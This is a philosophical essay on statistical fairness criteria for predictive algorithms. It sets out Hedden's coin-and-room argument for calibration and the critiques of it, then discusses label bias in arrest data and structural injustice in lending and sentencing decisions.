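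Hedden says that the best response is often to gather more information, here by examining the coins. When that is impossible, he allows that we may face a real dilemma, in which whatever we do is unfair. If we don't, calibration and blindness can't both be requirements of fairness, and he would give up blindness.

The case does show that an algorithm cannot always satisfy both, but I find it less persuasive about which one should take priority in court. The algorithm bases its prediction entirely on which room a person is in, so it treats each person purely as a member of a group, which is what defenders of individual judgement most object to. That objection seems weak in the coin case because people have not been oppressed on the basis of their room.

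Blindness in the narrow sense would also be easy to restore without changing any scores. Suppose everyone in room A received a green key and everyone in room B a red one. An algorithm that used key colour instead of the room would be formally blind and perfectly calibrated, and everyone in room B would still get 0.3.

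## The argument that a calibrated, group-blind predictor is fair

With Hedden's unlabelled coins, a predictor could not both ignore the rooms and be calibrated. In the main argument of *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, each coin has its chance of landing heads printed on it, so a predictor can do both. This predictor seems fair to everyone, yet it fails the ten criteria on Hedden's list other than calibration.

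### People, coins and rooms

The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. An algorithm that reads the number on each person's coin and reports it as that person's score is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of the other ten.

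The first premise follows from the meaning of "require", and it allows a single artificial case to settle the matter. But Hedden uses "fair" narrowly, to ask whether an algorithm is unfair to people in virtue of their group membership. An employer who rejects someone for poor eye contact may be treating that person badly, but isn't being unfair in this sense unless eye contact is related to the person's group.

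Hedden supports the second premise with an example. One lottery gives each person a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and another sends each person to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts heads if the number on the coin is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. The room affects neither the number nor the prediction, and no other method would predict better. Hedden adds that we could attach prizes or fines to the predictions without making anything unfair. This is a reply to the objection that the algorithm is fair only because nothing depends on its predictions.

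A numerical example supports the third premise. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their numbers imply, there will be 9 + 1 = 10 heads in room A and 6 + 4 = 10 in room B. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the numbers on the coins are distributed differently.

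| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All errors | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Tails, among those predicted tails | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
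| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Each row shows a violation of one criterion. The predictor remains calibrated because a coin marked 0.75 lands heads three times in four whichever room it is in. The equal base rates matter because the impossibility results had made unequal base rates look like the source of the problem.

Fair lotteries would hardly ever produce rooms like these. Randomly dividing these forty people into two groups of twenty would give exactly this split about once in 138 billion draws. But the case only has to be possible for the argument to work, and most draws would leave at least small gaps in the error rates.

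Hedden also makes the argument without coins. He imagines a calibrated algorithm that predicts something like reoffending, and a lottery that assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, and injustice may have shaped the records it uses, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

### Clear cases and close calls

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. In room A, it has a 25% chance of being wrong about a coin marked 0.75 and a 12.5% chance of being wrong about a coin marked 0.125. In room B, every prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong. If someone carried a coin marked 0.6 from room B into room A, the algorithm would treat it the same way.

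This is the problem of infra-marginality, which Hedden traces to a 2002 article by Ian Ayres on racial disparities in policing. A group's marginal members are the people whose risk is right at the threshold. A single threshold for calibrated scores treats marginal people alike, whatever their group. Error rates also depend on people whose risk is far from the threshold, so the rates vary with how risk is spread within each group.

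Equalising the error rates would not improve the predictions for room B, because they already use the best evidence available. Unless the designer predicts heads for everyone or for no one, the only way to make both error rates match is to predict less accurately in room A.

ProPublica applied the same cutoff to Black and white defendants in Broward County, and the scores were roughly calibrated by race. Differences in how risk was distributed between the two groups could therefore have produced much of the gap in false positive rates, even if the software treated equally risky people alike. This explanation would not show that the distribution of risk was just.

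### Unfair predictors, unfair decisions and unfair societies

A court's use of a risk score can have unjust results even if the predictor is fair. Hedden lists other possible sources of the injustice. Society may have given some people worse records or fewer opportunities. The court may misuse the scores, for example by choosing a bad threshold. Using the scores may also have side effects, such as reinforcing a stereotype, even if every prediction and decision is fair.

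The same error rates can also be harmful in one use and harmless in another. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* retells Castro's case of a city that offers free anger-management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. Men are more often violent, so the false positive rate is higher for men. The men wrongly flagged receive counselling they didn't need, and it's hard to see what they could complain about. If a court used the same predictions to detain people, these men would be jailed for crimes they were not going to commit.

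Hedden illustrates the choice of where to intervene with a congestion charge. Charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour reduces traffic, but the fee takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. Exempting poor drivers would complicate the scheme and bring back some of the traffic. Hedden thinks it would be better to charge everyone and cut income tax for lower earners. Similarly, he thinks designers of predictive algorithms should aim for accurate and fair predictions, and leave the government to deal with inequality by other means, such as criminal justice reform or reparations.

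The analogy is less reassuring for defendants, because a tax cut can repay a driver for the charge but a later reform can't give a prisoner back the extra year. Hedden recognises that better remedies may be politically impossible, and that a company selling risk scores can't change tax law or sentencing policy. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of the consequences of using it, rather than any unfairness in its predictions.

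### Whether people are like coins

We can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to rely on what happened with other people. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that this difference matters morally.

Viganò and colleagues imagine an insurer with two ways to set a driver's premium. One model uses only that person's driving history. The other uses the accident records of people of similar age and sex, so a careful driver may pay more because others were careless. They think that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, which the second model violates. Other considerations can outweigh this claim, for instance when a doctor needs group statistics to save a patient. But a prediction based on other people's data needs a justification, and part of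 it might be that the prediction's errors do not fall disproportionately on one group.

If so, equal error rates could be required for predictions like those of COMPAS, even though they are not required for coins. Viganò and colleagues compare this to a claim that whales must be blue to be healthy. Healthy red whales of one kind refute the general claim, but another kind might still need to be blue to be healthy.

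Fleisher replies with a different coin example, in which a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the number on each coin comes from tossing others in its batch. The predictions are now based on data about other coins, and they still seem fair. Viganò and colleagues could answer that coins have no claim to be treated as individuals. The version with reoffending is therefore a better reply, since it bases predictions about people on other people's records. Perhaps that wrongs all the defendants, but no one is wronged because of being in room B. Equalising the error rates between the rooms also wouldn't treat any of the defendants more as individuals.

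Equal error rates might still be necessary when a predictor relies on other people's data and the groups matter socially, as races do. No example involving randomly assigned rooms can rule that out. But Viganò and colleagues show only that some criterion could be required in such cases, without saying which. Their complaint about being judged by other people's behaviour gives no particular reason to choose equal error rates.

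### Criteria that pass the coin test

Hedden's list does not include every statistical criterion, and others besides calibration may pass the same test.

One of these is base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 40% of another default on loans, the first group's average score should be ten percentage points higher. Eva reasons that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference in how the groups behave.

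The coins satisfy this requirement. The average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room, so both differences are zero. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the difference in average scores between groups equals the difference in base rates. No calibrated algorithm could therefore be a counterexample to base rate tracking. Stewart and colleagues also show that base rate tracking conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases, so replacing calibration with base rate tracking wouldn't remove the dilemma. Calibration also implies "spanning", a criterion from Nielsen and Stewart's *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), but spanning is compatible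 with equal error rates.

Eva goes further and argues that an algorithm can satisfy base rate tracking and be fair without being calibrated. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reproduces his example of an insurer that uses credit scores alone to predict accidents among four equally sized groups of drivers.

| | Accident rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
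| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

A score of 5% overstates the risk more for old drivers than for young ones, and a score of 10% overstates it more for young drivers. For both age groups, the average score is 7.5% and the average accident rate is 3.75%. Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither group and is fair.

Hu doubts this, with good reason. Credit doesn't predict risk among young drivers, but the insurer gives those with bad credit twice the score of those with good credit. The young drivers with bad credit are in the same position as the Black defendants in the earlier example, whose housing had no bearing on their risk. Lower scores for other young drivers do little to make up for this. Hedden can say that calibration detects a real unfairness here, which base rate tracking misses because it considers only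 average scores.

### What unequal errors are evidence of

A court might also show bias in how it weighs false positives against false negatives. Hellman holds that whether a score is equally accurate for each group bears on what we should believe, while the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate bears on what we should do. This is because a higher ratio for Black defendants may suggest that a court is less worried about wrongly detaining them. In Broward County, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as potential evidence of unfairness but does not claim that fairness always requires equal ratios.

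The coin example shows why the evidence can mislead. The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the threshold of 0.5 gives the two errors equal weight in both rooms. A court's thresholds are a better guide to how it weighs errors. If the scores are calibrated, a court that uses one threshold for everyone gives the two errors the same relative weight in every group, whatever the ratios are.

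Fleisher proposes treating all statistical criteria, including calibration, as evidence. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent owner may have handled the weapon. Similarly, a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it. For pretrial detention, Fleisher thinks unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness than calibration is of fairness, because they show which group is more exposed to needless imprisonment.

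Hedden already accepts that violations can be prima facie evidence, so the disagreement is about what they are evidence of and how strong that evidence is. On Fleisher's own account, how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. If base rates differ and a tool is calibrated but imperfect, its error rates can't all match across groups, however fair or unfair it is in other respects, so a gap does little to distinguish a fair tool from an unfair one. A large gap would be stronger evidence of unfairness if base rates were equal, because real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk.

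But Fleisher asks a broader question, since an algorithm is part of a system that includes police, courts and the distribution of jobs and housing. He takes the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants as evidence of injustice in that system. Hedden can agree and add that the injustice lies in society rather than in the predictor.

They also agree that equalising error rates may achieve nothing. A designer could equalise false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores until enough harmless white people were in jail, but this would not help any Black defendant. Fleisher calls this news management, meaning that the designer has changed the evidence of unfairness without changing its causes.

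### Whether fairness requires calibration

Hedden gives only a brief positive argument for calibration. If scores are not calibrated, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups, which seems to treat people differently because of their group. The coin example does not refute the calibration criterion, but it gives no further support for it, and Hedden concludes only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary.

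Fleisher offers a counterexample in which a city scores houses from 1 to 10 for lead paint. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to have it. Missing a case could poison a child, while unnecessary work does comparatively little harm, so the city gives every house a 10. Houses scored 10 therefore have lead paint more often when their owners are Black than when they are white, but nobody has a complaint. Hedden's best reply is that this 10 is a decision rather than a prediction. The city could have estimated each house's risk accurately, set its threshold for action near zero, and sent workers to the same houses.

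Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on who uses the score and for what. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which normally requires that a practice leave a socially important group worse off than others. In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1 to them, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If their chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. If all values of p are equally common, Ann, whose scores are accurate, gains an average of 0.25 per film on offer. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high because the service is miscalibrated for men. He will watch every film he has a true chance above 0.3 of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21.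 This miscalibration makes men worse off, and Loi and Heitz call it discrimination.

In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge starts from calibrated scores and uses different thresholds for men and women to equalise their error rates. Men and women judged "high-risk" then have different rates of reoffending. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to people kept in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend are detained at the same rate, so by this measure neither sex is worse off and the judge does not discriminate. They acknowledge that other measures of harm could give different results.

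Hedden can easily answer the second example because the judge's scores are calibrated. The verdicts differ in predictive value between men and women, but equal predictive value is one of the ten criteria he rejects. Loi and Heitz reply that the verdict is what affects the prisoners. That is true, but it means that we should assess the judge's thresholds, which are part of the decision. The thresholds are also open to criticism, because if men reoffend more, the judge may have to detain women at a level of risk that would get a man released.

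Lippert-Rasmussen describes a case that is harder for Hedden in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. Five hundred men and five hundred women apply for a job. Past sexism has kept women from gaining experience, and as a result far fewer women than men are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex and correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

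| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Rightly judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Share of these positive judgments that are right | 84% | 27% |

This committee would pass a standard test for hiring bias, in which researchers send out identical applications under men's and women's names. Most people would say that it treats the applicants fairly, but its positive judgments are much better evidence about men than about women. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if this isn't unfair in hiring, it isn't unfair in sentencing either. He considers whether it matters that one decision uses an algorithm, imposes a harm, or is made by the state, and concludes that none of these differences explains why calibration should matter only in court.

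Hedden could again point out that these are yes-or-no judgments, so the example involves unequal predictive value. But the example can easily be restated with scores. Of the 260 people judged qualified, 180 are, so a committee that ignored sex might give each of them a score of 0.69. That is too low for the men and too high for the women. To calibrate the scores, the committee would have to raise men's scores because they are men. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that Hedden has it backwards in this case, because calibration requires treating the groups differently.

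The same conflict arose with the unlabelled coins, where Hedden was inclined to give up blindness if no better information was available. That seemed reasonable for coins, but it is much harder to believe that fairness requires an employer to add points for being male because sexism has made men better qualified. The employer might be permitted to use sex to improve its predictions, but a male applicant who didn't get those points would have a weak complaint. Calibration is therefore probably not necessary for fairness in every case. Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that a lack of calibration is unfair unless it reflects different base rates.

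### Calibrated for which groups?

Hu questions the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for different people. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many people in each group have the predicted outcome.

| | Men | Women |
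|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

A score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, but to 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. If Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, scores 8, we would estimate her risk at 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use everything in the table. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to put her in, and defenders of calibration by race have given no argument that it is.

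Requiring calibration for every group would be too demanding, because we can always group together the people an imperfect tool got wrong, and its scores will not be calibrated for them. Computer scientists have developed methods that calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once, but the scores will always be uncalibrated for some groups. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration.

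Hedden can concede that calibration by race doesn't reveal Emily's true risk. It still guarantees that, once we know her score, learning only her race gives us no reason to revise our estimate. A judge who knows only a defendant's score and race therefore has no reason to read an 8 differently for Black and white defendants. Hu considers guarantees about groups "cold comfort" to individuals, and Emily may have a complaint about how the tool scores women. But that is a reason to calibrate by sex as well, and it doesn't make calibration by race worthless. Hu's objection also applies to equal error rates and base rate tracking, so it doesn't favour them over calibration.

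The formula is incomplete because it doesn't specify which groups matter. Someone has to decide that scores should be calibrated by race and sex but not by whether a person's house number is even. The obvious reason is that race and sex have shaped how societies treat people. A defender of calibration can accept this, but then what fairness requires depends partly on social facts about the groups, not only on predictions and outcomes.

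### A calibrated score that denies good borrowers

Even if fairness requires calibration, a calibrated score can be unfair. Eva gives the example, which Fleisher retells, of a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone in order to discriminate against Black people. The following version uses invented numbers for two neighbourhoods.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Default rate for each race | Score |
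|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Westside | 200 | 800 | 5% | 0.05 |

The scores don't use race as an input, and they are perfectly calibrated by race. Among those who score 0.20, 160 of the 800 Black applicants and 40 of the 200 white applicants default, which is 20% of each group. If the bank refuses anyone with a score above 0.10, it turns away 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants.

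Now suppose that half of the people of each race in Eastside have always paid their bills on time, and that 4% of them default, compared with 36% of the other half. The bank has these payment records but ignores them, so it refuses 400 Black applicants who are safer than the average applicant in Westside, 384 of whom would have repaid. If it used the records, it would score these applicants at 0.04 and lend to them. Both ways of scoring Eastside are calibrated by race, so a test for calibration can't distinguish them, even if the bank chose the cruder one to keep Black borrowers out.

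Hedden accepts that calibration is "likely not sufficient". He suggests that fairness may also restrict how the algorithm works, for instance by forbidding proxies for race. That would rule out the bank's use of neighbourhood, but it is hard to say which inputs are proxies. His coin example suggests a different condition, that an algorithm should not ignore available evidence that would improve its predictions. The algorithm in that example meets this condition because the number on the coin is the best evidence available, whereas the bank ignores payment records that would show which people in Eastside are safe borrowers.

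The bank would violate a requirement to use all the relevant evidence, but an auditor could not detect this from the scores and outcomes alone. The auditor would also have to know what else was in the bank's files.

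## The argument that even an unbiased predictor can be unfair

The bank in the last example treated people unfairly by ignoring payment records that would have improved its predictions. That complaint doesn't apply to a predictor that makes no mistakes. Laufer (2019) describes such a predictor in *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate engineering thesis at Princeton, and concludes that it can still be unfair.

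### A predictor that is never wrong

In Laufer's example, every Black defendant goes on to have a record of reoffending and no other defendant does. The algorithm doesn't receive anyone's race, but it uses information about defendants' friends, families, finances and psychology, which together happen to identify race perfectly. It therefore gives every Black defendant a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

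Everyone with a 1 has a record of reoffending and no one with a 0 does, so the scores are calibrated within groups and meet both balance conditions. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so the court doesn't have to give up one criterion to get another.

The example passes partly because it contains no white reoffenders whose scores could differ from those of Black reoffenders. In a milder version, 60 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants have a record of reoffending, and the algorithm gives those 80 people a 1 and the other 120 a 0. Both groups now include reoffenders and non-reoffenders, and the algorithm makes no errors in either. Its scores also no longer match race exactly, since 40 Black defendants score 0 and 20 white defendants score 1. But it still flags Black defendants three times as often as white defendants, so it fails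 statistical parity.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that standard tests find nothing wrong here because most definitions of fairness treat bias as a departure from whatever would maximise the decision-maker's profit. If a court wants to detain exactly those people who will reoffend, a perfect predictor lets it do so, and there is no bias under these definitions. Kasy would prefer researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both across and within groups.

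Laufer reports that others had explored the idea that even perfectly unbiased algorithms "may be untenable" if they treat groups differently. His footnote credits correspondence with the philosopher Annette Zimmermann, who had forthcoming work on the topic. He doesn't say what would make such algorithms untenable, which depends on how the record came to look as it does.

The record could be false, because the police watch Black people more closely and miss offenses by others. It could also be true, either because injustice has led more Black people to reoffend or for reasons unrelated to injustice.

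Laufer's own example is policing. He says that if officers are more likely to search Black men, Black men will have more convictions, and recorded reoffending will depend on race. Other parts of his thesis fit a case where the record is accurate but its causes are unjust, since he argues from Philadelphia court data that imprisonment itself leads to later convictions. He does not suggest that any racial difference arose without injustice contributing to it.

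### When the record is wrong

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects appear in accurate data. If sexist managers underrate women, the women's performance reviews are inaccurate. If a state unjustly underfunds some schools, their pupils may really leave with fewer skills, and data showing this are accurate. Arrest counts are an inaccurate measure of crime if policing is unequal. Earnings data can be accurate despite injustice, because a Black worker whom employers have kept in low-paid jobs really does earn less. Hellman expects better data collection to reduce the inaccuracies, but it would not address injustice whose effects the data already record correctly.

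Label bias is a mismatch between the outcome in the data and the fact of interest. A random mismatch would make predictions less precise without favouring anyone. The mismatch does more harm when it differs between groups, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal offending but unequal arrests. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), one of many works that use arrests as an example, attributes the bias in American crime data to police attention to poorer neighbourhoods.

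Suppose that all the defendants in Laufer's example, whatever their race, go back to carrying drugs, but the police search only the Black ones. The algorithm predicts convictions perfectly, but it predicts offending correctly only for the Black defendants. A Black defendant's score is accurate, but he can complain that other people did the same thing and scored 0. If the police instead arrest Black men who have done nothing, his score is also false, and his complaint is much stronger.

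Defenders of calibration can accept both complaints. The scores are badly miscalibrated when the outcome is offending rather than conviction, so they were unbiased only when measured against a bad record. If the record is false, the example shows that a predictor can pass every test against court data and still be unfair, but not that a predictor can be right about crime itself and still be unfair.

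Label bias can also make useful information misleading. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows how this happens with neighbourhoods. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half the residents in each of two districts, North and South, have an 80% chance of offending in any given year and the other half have a 20% chance. The police catch three-quarters of offenders in North but one-quarter in South. The table describes residents with no arrest last year.

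| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend this year | 39% | 47% |
| Will have an arrest this year | 29% | 12% |

The police in North catch most offenders, so a clean record there is stronger evidence that a person does not offend. People with clean records in North are therefore less likely to offend than those in South, but they are more than twice as likely to be arrested. If a designer adds district to the model, it will predict arrests better but wrongly rank people with clean records in North as more likely to offend than those in South.

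Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule from this. A designer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome. When they tried it on 25,918 felony cases from one American county, they had to simulate who went on to offend, and whether the model should include location depended on the assumptions they made. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) discusses the same example, in which researchers observe arrests and neighbourhoods but never the behaviour itself.

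### How far arrests depart from offending

Nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with arrests, so researchers use other imperfect measures of behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two such studies. One used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. It found that the police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did, because officers concentrated on certain parts of the city. The other used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that the police issued more tickets in some neighbourhoods than the amount of speeding could explain.

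Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how unrecorded crime affects risk scores. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that 10,000 people would get on four existing tools, none of which uses race. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age band with similar arrest records, and found small differences in score.

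They then used two national surveys to estimate how often offences lead to arrest. In one, people report their own drug offences and drunk driving, and in the other, victims report thefts, robberies, assaults and sexual offences. Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate gives the number of offences, so 100 arrests at a rate of 5% imply 2,000 offences, of which 1,900 are unrecorded. Zilka and colleagues assigned the unrecorded offences at random to people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests. They then compared Black and white people again, matching them on recorded and simulated offences together. The table shows how much higher Black people scored, as a percentage of each tool's range.

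| | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap grows because a Black person and a white person with the same number of offences tend to have different numbers of arrests, and the tools count only arrests. An audit that compares people with similar arrest records will therefore miss most of the problem. The Black–white gaps stayed much the same when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people did not. The extra offences are simulated, people may misreport what they have done, and national arrest rates may not fit one Texas county. The exact size of the gap is therefore less certain than the finding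 that it is larger than it looks.

For violent crime, however, data that use arrests as the label may understate offending by Black people relative to white people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Within a given state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

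Most of the difference arises because police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders make arrests in fewer cases, so it doesn't show that the police favour Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these agencies may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data leave out unreported crimes, but they cite surveys in which victims describe their attackers, and the racial make-up of violent offenders in those surveys roughly matches that of the people arrested. These findings suggest that much of the racial difference in violent arrests reflects a real difference in offending.

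Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyzed ProPublica's Broward County data using three statistical methods for estimating causal effects. They estimate that Black defendants' risk in the data is 12% to 19% higher than that of otherwise similar people, and they attribute the difference to racial bias. Two of the methods reweight or match defendants so that those being compared have similar recorded traits, and the third makes similar comparisons with a machine-learning model.

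That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The study has no separate measure of offending, so its estimate is the difference that remains after adjusting for recorded traits. One of those traits is criminal history, which unequal policing would distort, and unrecorded differences could explain some of the remainder. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but the victim surveys are such evidence, at least for violence. Their argument about accuracy is more persuasive. If rearrest is a distorted measure of crime, a tool can become worse at predicting rearrest without becoming worse at predicting crime.

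A court therefore has good reason to distrust the label if its tool predicts any new arrest, including arrests for drugs. But if the tool predicts only violence, the court can't dismiss the whole racial difference as an artefact of policing, and it has to consider what follows if some of it is real.

### Four applicants with the same risk

A real difference in offending may still have unjust causes. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are concerned with structural injustice, harm to groups that results from the normal working of institutions and social practices, even if no official intends it. They distinguish it from historical injustice, past wrongs for which the victims and their descendants never received restitution. On their simplified picture, historical injustice can cause a group's present disadvantage, and structural injustice explains why the disadvantage persists.

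Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument starts from the maxim that like cases must be treated alike. They take this to be a requirement of procedural justice, which concerns how institutions reach decisions, whereas substantive justice concerns who ends up with what. The maxim can't be applied until someone decides which similarities matter, and the same problem arises in the dispute over error rates and calibration. Computer scientists have formalised the maxim by requiring that two people's chances of an outcome differ no more than the people themselves do. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that this only moves the moral judgement into the choice of how to measure the differences between people.

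The main example is a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts defaults accurately and gives the same result for everyone with the same risk. Applicant A is a single mother who has gaps in her career because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district that lenders once redlined, with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. D has not faced comparable injustice. All four are likely to default, and the lender turns them all down.

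If credit risk is the only relevant similarity, the lender has treated like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that the effect of injustice on a person's position is also relevant. On their view, A, B and C differ from D in an important way that the risk score omits. A lender that relies on the score alone therefore treats unlike cases alike, which breaks the rule that seemed to make its procedure fair.

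They illustrate the omission with a causal diagram. One arrow runs from structural injustice (S) to the algorithm's inputs (I), such as postcode, and another runs from S to the target (T), the applicant's actual credit risk. The inputs go into a model (M), which produces a prediction (P) of the target. Postcode predicts default partly because injustice affects both where people live and whether they can repay. The predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice continues, but if conditions improved enough, postcode would stop predicting default.

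Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call structural injustice a confounding variable, a common cause that can make two things look more directly connected than they are. The term is correct but can suggest that the predictions are mistaken. Overlooking a common cause would mislead someone about whether B and C would become safer borrowers by moving to another postcode, but not about whether they will repay the loan they have applied for. If each of the four has a 30% chance of default, a model with full information about S would still estimate 30% for each.

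Better data can therefore correct label bias but can't resolve this complaint. The omitted information matters only if injustice is a reason to treat people with the same risk differently. The diagram shows that injustice is one cause of A's risk. The argument depends on the moral question of whether this gives the lender a reason to treat A differently from someone else with the same risk.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that if the lender is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged one of two applicants with the same score, it should offer that applicant a more lenient rate. If the lender is unsure, it should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while it finds out more. Someone who goes straight from a score to a belief about how to treat a person, without considering such questions, is guilty of what they call doxastic negligence, or carelessness in forming beliefs.

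D may object that he has to pay more than A for the same risk. His risk might come from an illness or a failed business that he couldn't help, so anyone making the argument has to explain why injustice justifies leniency when bad luck doesn't. One possible answer is that victims of injustice have claims against the people and institutions responsible. This answer is strongest if the lender once redlined the district where B and C live. It is weaker if the lender is a new company that had nothing to do with redlining or with the lack of childcare that held A back.

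Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also argue that equal scores can hide unlike cases because the same decision can affect people differently. Ana, a Black woman, and Betty, a white woman, are in similar positions when they apply for a loan, and the lender refuses both. The refusal may harm Ana more, because it will combine with later decisions that disadvantage her in other parts of her life. This argument is easier to accept, since it is normal to consider how much harm a decision will do. But it doesn't make injustice relevant in its own right, because Betty would have the same claim to leniency if an illness had left her with as few alternatives as Ana.

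### Whether equal risk is the only relevant likeness

The lender can reply that a loan decision is about repayment, so the only relevant fact about A and D is that they are equally likely to default. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes don't have the same prospects of benefit or harm. If risk is the only feature that justifies refusing a loan, A and D should have the same prospects. But the principle doesn't specify which features justify unequal outcomes, so Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could accept it and still disagree with the lender by counting exposure to injustice as one of them.

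Which features belong on that list depends on the purpose of the decision. Suppose two patients have the same contagious disease, and one caught it because her employer illegally withheld protective equipment. A health officer has equal reason to isolate both, because how a person was infected doesn't affect how contagious they are. The woman may have a claim to compensation or to more comfortable conditions in isolation, but not to avoid isolation. If the officer were instead punishing patients for being ill, how she caught the disease would matter a great deal.

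Lending is closer to isolation in this respect, which supports the lender's reply. Sentencing, however, is meant partly to prevent crime and partly to punish it, so a defendant's history of disadvantage may be relevant to the sentence even if it doesn't affect the risk. The reply is right that injustice needn't change a prediction, but it goes too far if it rests on the assumption that prevention is the only aim of every decision based on the prediction.

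### Whether a perfect predictor judges individuals

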